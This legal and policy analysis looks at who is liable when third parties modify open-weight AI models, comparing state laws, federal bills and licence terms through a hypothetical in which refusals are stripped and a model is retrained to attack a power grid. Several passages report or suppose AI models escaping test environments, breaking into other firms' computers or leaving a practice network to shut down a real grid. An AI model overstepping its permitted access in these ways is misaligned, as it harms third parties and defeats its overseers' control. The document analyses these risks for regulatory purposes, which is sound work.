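Williams and colleagues argue for regulating modifiers directly, not only the original developer. If the developer has complied with every rule and a modifier then makes the model dangerous, a regulator with no power over modifiers can't intervene. The developer also can't predict every modification, whereas a modifier working in one field may find it easier to foresee the risks of its own change. With direct duties, well-meaning modifiers would know what the law requires of them. Even a light duty to register would let regulators see who is modifying powerful models and how.

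Aviation offers a precedent. In the United States and the European Union, a company that wants to alter a certified aircraft must get a supplemental certificate, which covers the effect of the change on the whole aircraft, not just the new part. A very extensive redesign can require a new certificate for the whole aircraft. E's retraining looks like that kind of redesign. But B needs only a computer to modify a model, so B could hide the change more easily than an airline could hide an altered aircraft.

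The first argument against regulating modifiers is that there are so many of them. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Such rules would be expensive to enforce and would burden small firms most, some of which would leave the market or ignore the law. There may be too few experts to assess every modifier properly. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to judge how they have changed it, particularly if they weakened its safeguards by accident.

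Regulating only original developers also has drawbacks. A developer that had to prevent harmful modifications might forbid nearly all modifications, or keep its customers' conversations for long periods to prove that it was monitoring them. Many duties that would work for a hosted model, such as vetting customers and cutting off access, are impractical once the weights are public.

Williams and colleagues, who write mainly about Britain and the EU, recommend starting with voluntary guidance. When legislation on original developers arrives, they want it to require those developers to consider likely modifications. Modifiers would be given duties later, if modified models continued to cause harm. Those duties would apply only if the original model was regulated and the modifier either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reason to think the change could create an unacceptable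 risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a marked gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of computing. Williams and colleagues suggest that the cutoff for heavy computing start as high as 10% of the threshold that brings original models under regulation.

This would cover all three modifiers. B altered the safeguards on purpose. C made the model much better at hacking. E used 4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the 10^25 threshold that would apply if regulation of original models began at 10^26. Each would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk, for instance by confining the model to a restricted environment. C would probably have broken the second duty, because it let D steal its copy.

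B would not register. The duty gives a regulator grounds to act against somebody like B, if the regulator can find them, but it does not compensate the operator. That is a good reason to keep A answerable too, and Williams and colleagues say their approach would do so.

### Ball's draft: the fine-tuner as developer

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked in the White House in 2025, drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Under this proposed federal statute, anyone who fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially changes its weights, "is a developer of that fine-tuned model" (Ball, 2025). The definition applies however little the modification cost. B, C and E would each be the developer of their own version, but D, who only connected the model to other software, would not be a developer.

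Nothing in the draft ends A's responsibility. A is still the developer of the original model, and the definition of a developer covers anyone who decides whether and how to release a model. The draft leaves lawsuits to the common law, but says courts should consider how the developer distributed the model, for example as downloadable weights or as a hosted service, and whether anyone had "material control". Material control requires both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify the system in the setting where it did the harm.

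A had no material control over B's copy because A had no practical means of directing it. A's lawyers would stress this, and the operator's lawyers would answer that A gave up control when it chose how to distribute the model. Ball leaves that argument to the court. The draft states that the two considerations do not create a defence or a presumption either way, and do not change the burden of proof.

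Being labeled a developer would also place little burden on most modifiers. The duty to publish a safety framework applies only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years. B, C and E would probably fall below that threshold, and A might too if the $150 million model was its main project. The draft would help the operator mainly by making it harder for C or E to claim that they merely used somebody else's model.

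### SB 813: from a defence to a piece of evidence

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a safe harbor that could expire. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the March version, the state's Attorney General would have authorised private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A defendant could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that the model had a valid certificate from one of these organisations at the time of the injury. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. Each organisation would have had to decide how long its certificates lasted and how large an update would require a new one.

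The rule on updates seems to have been written for a developer that improves its own product, and it left unclear what should happen in the standing example. The operator would argue that the model that attacked the grid was B's copy, which nobody had certified. A would reply that it was being sued over the certified original. The operator probably had the better argument, since the certifier had never examined a version without refusals. But if C had obtained a certificate for its retrained model, it could have used the defence even after carelessly letting D steal the model, because the defence was open to any defendant and covered negligence.

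The committee's staff objected that a company with a certificate would have little reason to keep looking for new dangers. They also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier. Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that courts could already take a developer's compliance with good standards into account, and that a developer should not escape liability when the standards were bad.

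In response, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this version. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption gave A very little protection, since a plaintiff suing for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness.

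A later amendment also removed the presumption, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the bill was a plan for voluntary audit standards with two tiers, the stricter of which had to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. The final text dropped that requirement too.

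Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for approving independent auditors, but doesn't require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit over the development, modification or use of a model, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to what the plaintiffs' lawyers said courts could already do. A could show the jury its audit, and the operator could ask whether the auditors had ever tested a copy with the safeguards removed. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary and flexible in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, which doesn't mention protection from lawsuits.

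### The RISE Act: immunity for professional use

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a true immunity in June 2025, though for a much narrower set of cases. Under the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, a developer would not be liable for a model's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used it to serve a client. The developer would have to meet several conditions:

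- before deployment, publish a technical description of the model and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and keep both up to date
- give professionals clear documentation of the model's known limits and failures
- avoid recklessness and wilful misconduct

In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Sen. Cynthia Lummis's office said that her bill would not create blanket immunity and that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee.

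The bill would not shield A from liability for the attack on the grid. D is not a licensed professional serving a client, and the model made no error in the bill's sense, because it followed D's instructions.

If a company fine-tuned A's model to read X-rays and a doctor relied on a wrong result, both A and the company could seek immunity, because the bill counts anyone who trains or modifies a product as a developer. Each would presumably need to meet the conditions itself, but the bill does not specify what happens if A has published everything and the company nothing. A patient might then recover damages from the company alone, which would be sensible if the company's training caused the error but unfair if the fault was already in A's model.

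Under the RISE Act, a developer can lose its immunity if it fails to update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure, but only if that omission causes the harm. It does not lose immunity because someone else modifies the model. The Act therefore neither makes immunity lapse on modification, as SB 813 does, nor ends the original developer's responsibility at that point, and it leaves open how far the developer answers for what others do to its model.

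### A harbor earned by testing

None of these proposals expressly ties A's protection to the precaution that matters most in B's and C's cases, which is to test tampered copies before release. Williams and colleagues come near the idea in a footnote. They suggest exempting people who remove safeguards from their proposed duties if the original developer has shown that the model cannot pose an unacceptable risk even without them. That exemption would benefit B. A legislature could extend the same reasoning to A, and presume that a developer took reasonable care if it had:

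- tested a copy without refusals, and further copies retrained for dangerous skills up to a stated budget
- let independent evaluators check the work
- disclosed the results, including the bad ones
- found no unacceptable danger

The presumption would cover only the kinds of harm that A had tested for and modifications no larger than those it had tried.

In B's case, A would get no protection, because an honest test would have shown that the model could attack a grid once its refusals were removed. In C's case, A would be protected if it had spent about $2 million trying to make the model dangerously good at hacking and had failed. If A had spent $50,000, C's project would fall outside the tested range and ordinary negligence law would apply. E's $15 million retraining would probably fall outside the tested range too.

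The limit of A's testing could also mark where a modifier's duties begin. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar using safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. A modifier that stayed within the limits of the original developer's safety case would have little more to prove. E went well beyond those limits, so it would have to make its own safety case.

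This design would correct a bad incentive in negligence law, which gives A a reason not to investigate added skills because the results might help a plaintiff. If A thought it had a 1% chance of paying for a $600 million attack, complete protection would be worth $6 million to it, three times the cost of a test as large as C's project. A presumption that the operator could rebut would be worth less, but might still be worth more than the test costs.

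A might test up to the stated budget, gain protection and then stop looking, much as the Senate committee's staff feared with SB 813. Tests can also miss abilities that a more skilled attacker would find. SB 813's original defence depended on a certificate being in force at the time of the injury. That suits a hosted model, which the developer can fix or withdraw. But if a certifier cancelled the certificate for published weights, A would lose its protection and could do nothing to make the existing copies safer. For an open-weight model, it would be fairer to judge the tests by what competent evaluators knew on the day of release.

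The presumption would also have to be stronger than the one in the 2025 version of SB 813, or no developer would spend $2 million to get it. One way to strengthen it would be to make the operator prove that A's tests fell short of a published standard, that A hid a result, or that the evaluators missed a method of attack that was already well known.

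## How later state laws and federal bills treat modification by third parties

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which does not mention derivatives. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, but only California's is in force. By December 2026, there were several competing federal proposals to replace or supplement the state laws.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main idea |
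|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, takes effect at the start of 2027 | The same, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal bill, introduced September 2025 | Victims can sue over AI as they can over a defective product |
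| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, introduced July 2026 and since revised | Safety frameworks, with outside assessors for the largest developers |
| CLAIM Act | Federal draft, October 2026 | Third parties can sue AI developers more easily |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked October 2026, under revision | Outside evaluators, and court orders against dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill, newly introduced | Developers need approval before release |
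| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft, 2 December 2026 | Government testing, binding standards and a liability rule |

### Whose computation counts

SB 53 places its duties on "frontier developers". A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

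This clause covers models that pass the threshold only when their training stages are added together. For example, a company might train a model with 8×10^25 operations and then use another 4×10^25 for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total is 1.2×10^26, so the company is a frontier developer.

The clause is harder to apply when a developer starts from somebody else's model. E's model is the product of 2.4×10^26 operations, but E performed only 4×10^25 of them, and A performed the other 2×10^26. If E has to include A's operations, E is a frontier developer, and so is B, whose $300 copy also contains their results. Every hobbyist who published an altered copy of A's model would then have to publish a transparency report on it.

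The better reading of SB 53 is that each developer counts only its own computation. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use" to train the model, and E did not use A's computing power. On this reading, none of the three modifiers is a frontier developer. To qualify, E would have needed two and a half times as much computation as it used, which would have cost about $37.5 million at the rate it paid.

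SB 1047 would have made E a developer once it used 3×10^25 operations. Under SB 53, a modifier can do more than three times as much retraining before it has duties, but a company that retrains a model extensively can still pass the threshold. Cursor said the base model accounted for only a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2. A company that retrained A's model in the same proportion would use 6×10^26 operations of its own.

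Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must do little more than publish a transparency report at release and be honest about catastrophic risks.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft from June 2026, finds that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 share a pattern of safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The RAISE Act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. All three laws focus on the companies that train the largest models and do not regulate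 the great majority of modifiers. Ball, by contrast, would have made each of B, C and E the developer of their own version.

### From preventing harm to keeping promises

New York's law shows the change since SB 1047 most clearly, because the same act went from one approach to the other. In June 2025 the legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Harm done by an intervening person, such as D, counted against the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the person's act was foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

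Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments they enacted in 2026 brought it close to SB 53. They also removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, so the rule about intervening people had little remaining effect.

A legislature that imposes a duty to prevent harm must decide whose actions the duty covers. Under SB 1047, A could break the law because of a danger that B or C might create, so the bill had to specify which modifications A answered for, and its drafters never got the wording right. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a framework, departs from it, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or fails to report a serious incident. The first three depend only on A's conduct. If A did what it promised, it has complied even if B strips the safeguards and D attacks the grid. But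 if A promised to test a copy of the model with its refusals removed and skipped the test, it owes a penalty even if nobody ever downloads the model.

This addresses the main complaint of 2024, that developers would have to vouch for the work of strangers. The drawback is that A decides what to promise. SB 53 lists the subjects the framework must cover, including how developers assess dangerous capabilities, but unlike SB 1047, it does not list fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The Attorney General can enforce much more if A commits to $2 million of adversarial fine-tuning in its framework than if A barely discusses the subject. The penalties are also small. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, whereas A could have owed $15 million for a first violation of SB 1047.

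Modification still matters under SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to a disaster. Deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify, so if A publishes weights, it is hard for A to argue that it can ignore what people will do to them. The framework must also address whether the model has dangerous capabilities, and A's model has one even with its refusals in place. The duty therefore covers B's case fairly well but C's case poorly, because A's model lacked the ability until C added it.

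A could also violate the ban on misleading statements. If A assured the public that its safeguards kept criminals from using the model against infrastructure, while knowing that anyone could remove those safeguards for $300, the Attorney General would have a good case without needing a theory about who is responsible for B.

D's attack might not count as a catastrophe under these laws, though. SB 53's threshold is more than $1 billion in property damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a single incident. The attack caused $600 million in damage, which is above SB 1047's $500 million threshold but below SB 53's, so it would count under SB 53 only if the blackout also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

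The grid operator cannot sue under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which leave enforcement to the state. It can still sue A for negligence, and A's framework might help its case. If A publicly promised to test tampered copies but didn't, A would struggle to persuade a jury that reasonable care didn't require those tests. This gives a cautious developer another reason to promise little in its framework.

### The FRONTIER Act's definitions

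The first federal bill to adopt this approach came from a June 2026 discussion draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). On 23 July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the draft's provisions on the most advanced models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with five cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

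The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats SB 53's method of counting computation almost word for word, but defines a frontier developer more loosely. The definition covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and omits SB 53's reference to the computing power the person itself has used. Counting only E's own operations is still the more natural reading, since the alternative would again include B, but E could be less confident of it than in California.

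The June draft avoided the problem with B differently. Future of Privacy Forum notes that its definition of a frontier developer included a revenue threshold, which a hobbyist would not meet. The July bill sets financial thresholds only for its higher tiers. A *large* frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Only developers in that tier or above must publish a framework and hire an auditor to check that they follow it, so a company whose main project was a $150 million model would not have to do either.

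The bill also defines "substantial modification", but the definition is aimed at changes made by A. The term means a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment, and the examples include "enabling a new fine-tuning capability" and releasing weights. If A had offered its model only as a hosted service and later published the weights, publishing them would be a substantial modification. This rule is sensible because A's tests of a monitored service would not show what B could do with a downloaded copy.

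The bill uses the same term in its clause on counting computation, where it must mean additional training, because a change in deployment alone requires none. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set criteria for substantial modifications, and the department could resolve the inconsistency then.

A more serious problem is the definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights. SB 53 has a similar category but limits it to events that cause death or bodily injury. This definition has no such limit, so if A's licence forbade users to remove the safeguards, B's $300 modification would arguably be a critical safety incident, as would each of the many altered copies on Hugging Face. The drafters were surely thinking of intruders on A's own servers. Elsewhere they ask developers to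 secure only "nonpublic" weights, and they should have used the same word here.

The FRONTIER Act also fits the standing example better than SB 53 does in how it treats cyberattacks. SB 53 treats a cyberattack as a route to catastrophe only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and A could argue that D was supervising. The FRONTIER Act adds help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", if that help is not publicly available. A criminal directing a modified model would want this kind of help. But the bill keeps the threshold of $1 billion or 50 people, so D's attack could still fall below it.

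Licensed outside bodies would judge whether a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would accept the risk if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it. This test resembles the weighing a court does in a negligence case but is easier to satisfy. Suppose a release would bring $50 million in benefits and $6 million in expected harm, and the developer could halve the harm by spending $100,000 on early access for defenders. A court could call the developer careless for not spending the $100,000, but the developer would still meet the bill's standard because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

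### Blocking a release

Later proposals go beyond frameworks and let the government stop a dangerous model. This matters greatly for open weights, because an order made before publication keeps the model from B, C and E, but a later order cannot recall their copies.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

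The word "imminent" could determine how the draft applies to a model that is dangerous only after somebody modifies it. The government could argue that the risk in B's case is imminent because somebody will strip the safeguards within days of publication. Its argument would be much weaker in C's case, because C's project takes months and may fail.

The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports an objection from Nathan Calvin, who explained SB 1047's amendments in 2024 and now works at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin objects that the court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not be required to consider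 the harm of leaving the model unblocked. The objection is strongest for open weights, because a court can later lift an order that wrongly delays publication but cannot reverse a publication that it wrongly allowed.

The draft would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim describes this as a restriction on orders against the model itself, so it may not affect a suit for damages after an attack. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company's head of federal affairs called the language on state laws "not precise enough".

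The newest bills would give the government more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act that Representative Lori Trahan has put forward without Obernolte. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have advanced models evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. MONITOR would create a licensing scheme requiring developers to get approval before they release a model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards, while FRONTIER sets no binding federal standards.

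Like A's own tests, an evaluation would cover B's case only if it used a copy of the model with its refusals removed, and C's case only if the evaluators also tried to train the skill into the model. If the law required a new licence for every modified version, E could apply for one, but B would ignore the requirement.

Senators have meanwhile considered returning to a duty to prevent harm. In September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe releases (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the middle of that month they had not published a text. Such a duty would revive the argument over SB 1047, because the senators would have to decide whether developers must also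 design their models to prevent catastrophes that begin with someone else's fine-tuning.

### Bills that would help victims sue

Frameworks and licences do nothing to pay for the damage to the grid. Two federal proposals deal mainly with compensation.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue the developer on grounds such as defective design or inadequate warnings. The bill has no computing-power threshold, so it would apply to small models as well as A's. A deployer, meaning someone who puts an AI system to use, could be liable in the developer's place if they caused the harm by substantially modifying the system or deliberately misusing it.

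The bill is clearest about companies like E. If E retrains the model, offers it as a service and injures people through a fault that the retraining introduced, those people should be able to sue E as though it were the developer. For B's copy, the operator would still want to hold A liable, and would argue that the original is defective because its safeguards can be removed for $300. A would answer that nobody knows how to make better safeguards. Under the bill, the operator would not have to argue over whether software is a product, but would still lack the safer design that plaintiffs usually need to identify.

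Trahan's CLAIM Act, which she released as a draft on 7 October 2026, seems to address a different kind of accident. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would clarify developers' liability "when their agents cause harm" and make it easier for third parties to sue. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* similarly describes a draft to help people harmed by AI claim damages from the AI's developers.

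The grid operator is a third party in this sense, since it never dealt with A. Whether the CLAIM Act would help it depends on what the word "their" covers. An agent that A runs on its own servers is plainly A's. D's agent consists of B's copy, D's software and D's instructions, and A would argue that it only supplied a component. A bill meant to cover that component has to say so, preferably with a rule for modified versions.

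### Would the SAFE AI Act cover fine-tuned versions?

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Some critics object that it would make developers liable for versions of their models that other people fine-tune later. But Hashim and colleagues say developers would be liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties", and don't mention fine-tuning.

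The two descriptions are compatible, depending on who must not have intended the action. If that person is the model's user, the rule excludes D's attack, because D ordered it. If it is the developer, the rule covers nearly every crime committed with the model, because A intended none of them. SB 1047 required the state to show a lack of reasonable care, so A would be worse off under this second reading unless the draft has a similar condition.

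The sponsors' explanation supports the narrower meaning. When they published an outline in November, Jacobs complained that AI companies set their own rules even though their models had escaped from tests and broken into other firms' computers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Those were accidents in which a model went further than anyone had asked. A liability rule written with such accidents in mind would naturally cover actions that the user did not intend. On that reading, the critics are wrong about deliberate misuse by someone like D.

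They could still be right about accidents. Suppose C is an honest security firm, and nobody steals its model. C tells the model to attack a practice network, but the model gets onto the internet and shuts down a real power grid. If C's version still counts as one of A's models, A is liable, even though C's training made the accident possible and C's precautions should have prevented it. Ball's draft treats C as the developer of its own version, so C would be liable instead.

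Making C liable would be the better rule for that accident, provided C can pay, because C knew what it had added and ran the test. It would be a poor rule if A's original model had the same tendency to leave its test environment and A had kept quiet about it. The phrase "their models" doesn't cover either case, but the draft could do so by treating whoever fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result and keeping the original developer liable for tendencies that were already present.

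### B, C and E under each measure

The table uses the running example, in which D orders the attack, and counts only the computation each modifier did itself. If an entry mentions A, the original developer, the measure could affect A in that modifier's case.

| Measure | B ($300) | C ($2 million) | E ($15 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | B has no duties. A should assess the ability B exposed | C has no duties. A's assessment may miss the new skill | E has no duties, as it used fewer than 10^26 operations |
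| FRONTIER Act (July text) | As under SB 53 | As under SB 53 | Probably no duties, but the wording is looser |
| AI LEAD Act | Operator could sue A over weak safeguards, and perhaps B | C may be liable for the skill it added | E may be liable for faults it added |
| CLAIM Act | Depends on whether D's agent counts as A's | The same | The same |
| Anthropic's draft | Government might block A's release as an imminent risk | Imminence is hard to show | Imminence is hard to show |
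| MONITOR Act | Regulator could refuse A's release if it tests a copy without refusals | Only if it also tests for added skills | Only if it also tests large retraining |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing as under MONITOR. A probably not liable, because D intended the attack | The same | The same |

The measures already enacted are surprisingly lenient on E. SB 1047 would have given it a developer's full duties, and it is the modifier best able to carry them out. A legislature could fix this without adding duties for hobbyists by setting a lower threshold for modifiers, such as the 10^25 operations that Williams and colleagues suggest, and giving anyone above it a lighter version of a developer's duties.

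Federal law could also override the state laws. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the June draft might override all three state laws. According to Hashim, the July FRONTIER bill and Anthropic's draft would also have replaced state laws on frontier AI, while leaving child-safety laws and some others in place. By December the politics had shifted, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

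The grid operator's main concern is whether a federal law would also displace its negligence suit. A clause that displaces only state laws about frontier AI should not affect the suit, because ordinary negligence law isn't one of them. But American courts have sometimes treated damages awards as a form of state regulation that federal law can displace, and A's lawyers would certainly try that argument. Congress could block it by stating that the federal duties are a minimum and that people can still sue under state law.

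## Whether licences and acceptable-use terms protect the original developer

A developer can try to limit its liability without legislation, through the terms on which it publishes a model. Open-weight models normally come with a licence that lets people use and change the model under certain conditions. If A's licence denies all responsibility for what others do, A's lawyers will show it to the court after D's attack. The licence would do little to protect A from a claim by the grid operator, but it could matter a good deal in a dispute between A and a modifier with money.

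### Four clauses and what they do

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let people do almost anything with a model if they pass on the licence text and copyright notices. The blog tianpan.co lists OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek V4 among the models released on such terms. Meta publishes its Llama models under its own licence, which also restricts how people may use them.

A disclaimer of warranties means that the developer does not promise that the model works or is safe. Apache 2.0, for example, provides the work "AS IS". Without a disclaimer, C might argue that A had implicitly promised a model fit for C's purpose.

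A limit on liability bars the licensee from recovering damages, or caps the amount. Under Apache 2.0, contributors are not "liable to You for damages", even for negligence, unless the law requires otherwise. Meta's licence excludes liability for lost profits and all indirect losses, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability to a third party. Meta's licensees must indemnify Meta against any third-party claim "arising out of or related to your use or distribution" of the model, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. Apache 2.0 is narrower and requires a distributor to indemnify the original contributors only for warranties or other obligations that it chose to offer its own customers.

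An acceptable-use policy is a list of forbidden uses. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow one, and under the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to that policy. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences contain no such list.

| Clause in A's licence | If C sues A because the model failed | If the grid operator sues A |
|---|---|---|
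| "As is" disclaimer | Defeats a claim that A promised a working model | No effect |
| Limit on liability | Bars or reduces C's damages | No effect |
| Indemnity | No effect | A still owes the operator, but may seek reimbursement from C |
| Acceptable-use policy | Helps A if C broke it | Evidence for both sides |

### Why the licence does not bind the grid operator

A contract binds the people who agreed to it. B may have accepted A's terms by downloading the model, but the operator did not, and B had no power to waive the operator's rights. Similarly, a car maker and a driver cannot agree between themselves that an injured pedestrian will bear the cost of an accident. A's duty to take reasonable care towards the operator comes from the general law, so A cannot cancel it through an agreement with someone else. Apache 2.0 reflects this by excluding liability only "to You", meaning the licensee.

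The operator's position would be weaker if it had downloaded A's model itself, perhaps to look for flaws in its own network, because it would then be a licensee too. Apache 2.0 excludes damages arising "out of the use" of the work without specifying whose use, so A could argue that the exclusion covers D's attack. The operator would reply that its loss was unrelated to the copy it downloaded. The operator probably has the better argument, though A's is plausible.

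### What the indemnity is worth

Under the earlier verdict in C's case, A ends up paying $240 million and C $360 million if liability is joint and several and D cannot pay. If C had accepted an indemnity like Meta's, A would also ask C to cover A's $240 million, and C would bear the whole $600 million.

A might not be able to enforce the indemnity. Many American courts refuse to make one party pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly requires it, and Meta's clause covers "any claim" without mentioning Meta's own negligence. C would also dispute whether a claim over D's attack is "related to" C's use of the model, given that D stole the copy, though the phrase is broad enough that A could well win that point. Even with an enforceable indemnity, A could collect only what the modifier who gave it can pay, and of the three modifiers only E is likely to have useful assets or insurance.

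### A ban on misuse as evidence

Suppose A's policy forbids cyberattacks and the removal of safeguards. A's lawyers would present the ban as evidence of care, and the operator's lawyers would answer that A wrote it because A expected people to do these things.

The operator's point is sound but adds little, since the removal of safeguards was foreseeable anyway, and A would gain nothing by leaving the ban out. Permission to modify a model is also evidence that its developer expected modification. In its answers to developers' questions, Meta allows them to fine-tune Llama for more languages if they comply with the licence and the use policy, so it could hardly claim that it didn't expect people to fine-tune Llama.

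A's point is weaker than it sounds, because a ban is easy to write and D will ignore it. As tianpan.co notes, a downloaded model runs whether or not the user has complied with the licence. If A's tests had shown that the model could attack a grid once its refusals were removed, and A's only response was to forbid their removal, a jury might well conclude that A recognised the danger and did nothing effective about it.

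Restrictions influence honest modifiers more. If A's terms had required anyone who trained the model in hacking to keep the result on a secure system, C would have had a clear warning, and the jury would have a reason to put more of the fault on C for failing to comply.

### Do the terms reach modifiers?

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with acceptable-use policies account for a growing share of model downloads, mainly in place of licences that allow open use. But people often drop the terms when they pass a model on.

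*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) examined 908,449 models with a recorded ancestor or descendant and found that 119,898 of them (about 13.2%) did not carry forward restrictive terms from an ancestor. For example, one publisher had relabelled a derivative of Llama 3 as Apache 2.0. The rate among models that should have inherited restrictions must be higher, because the 13.2% is a share of all the models, including those whose ancestors had none. The count also seems to include other inherited conditions, such as a duty to share changes under the same licence, so it doesn't measure lost use restrictions alone.

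Some developers also drop licence terms when they build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the developers had removed restrictive clauses by choosing a permissive licence.

Even permissive licence terms tend to get lost. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from a data set through a model to an application. It covered models on Hugging Face in August 2025 that at least one user had "liked", along with their ancestors. The compliance audit included only chains in which every link had a permissive label. Of the 4,077 models in those chains, 95.8% lacked the full text of the licence, and only 3.2% had both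 the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications, which were on GitHub, 74.2% had both. Even when a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications using it preserved its notice.

This audit matters to A because the licence text that is usually missing contains the disclaimer and the limit on liability. Someone who sees only a tag reading "apache-2.0" may never have read either clause. A could argue that the tag refers to a well-known document, but a court might not treat the tag as agreement to everything in that document. The audit doesn't show how often people break use restrictions, because permissive licences have none.

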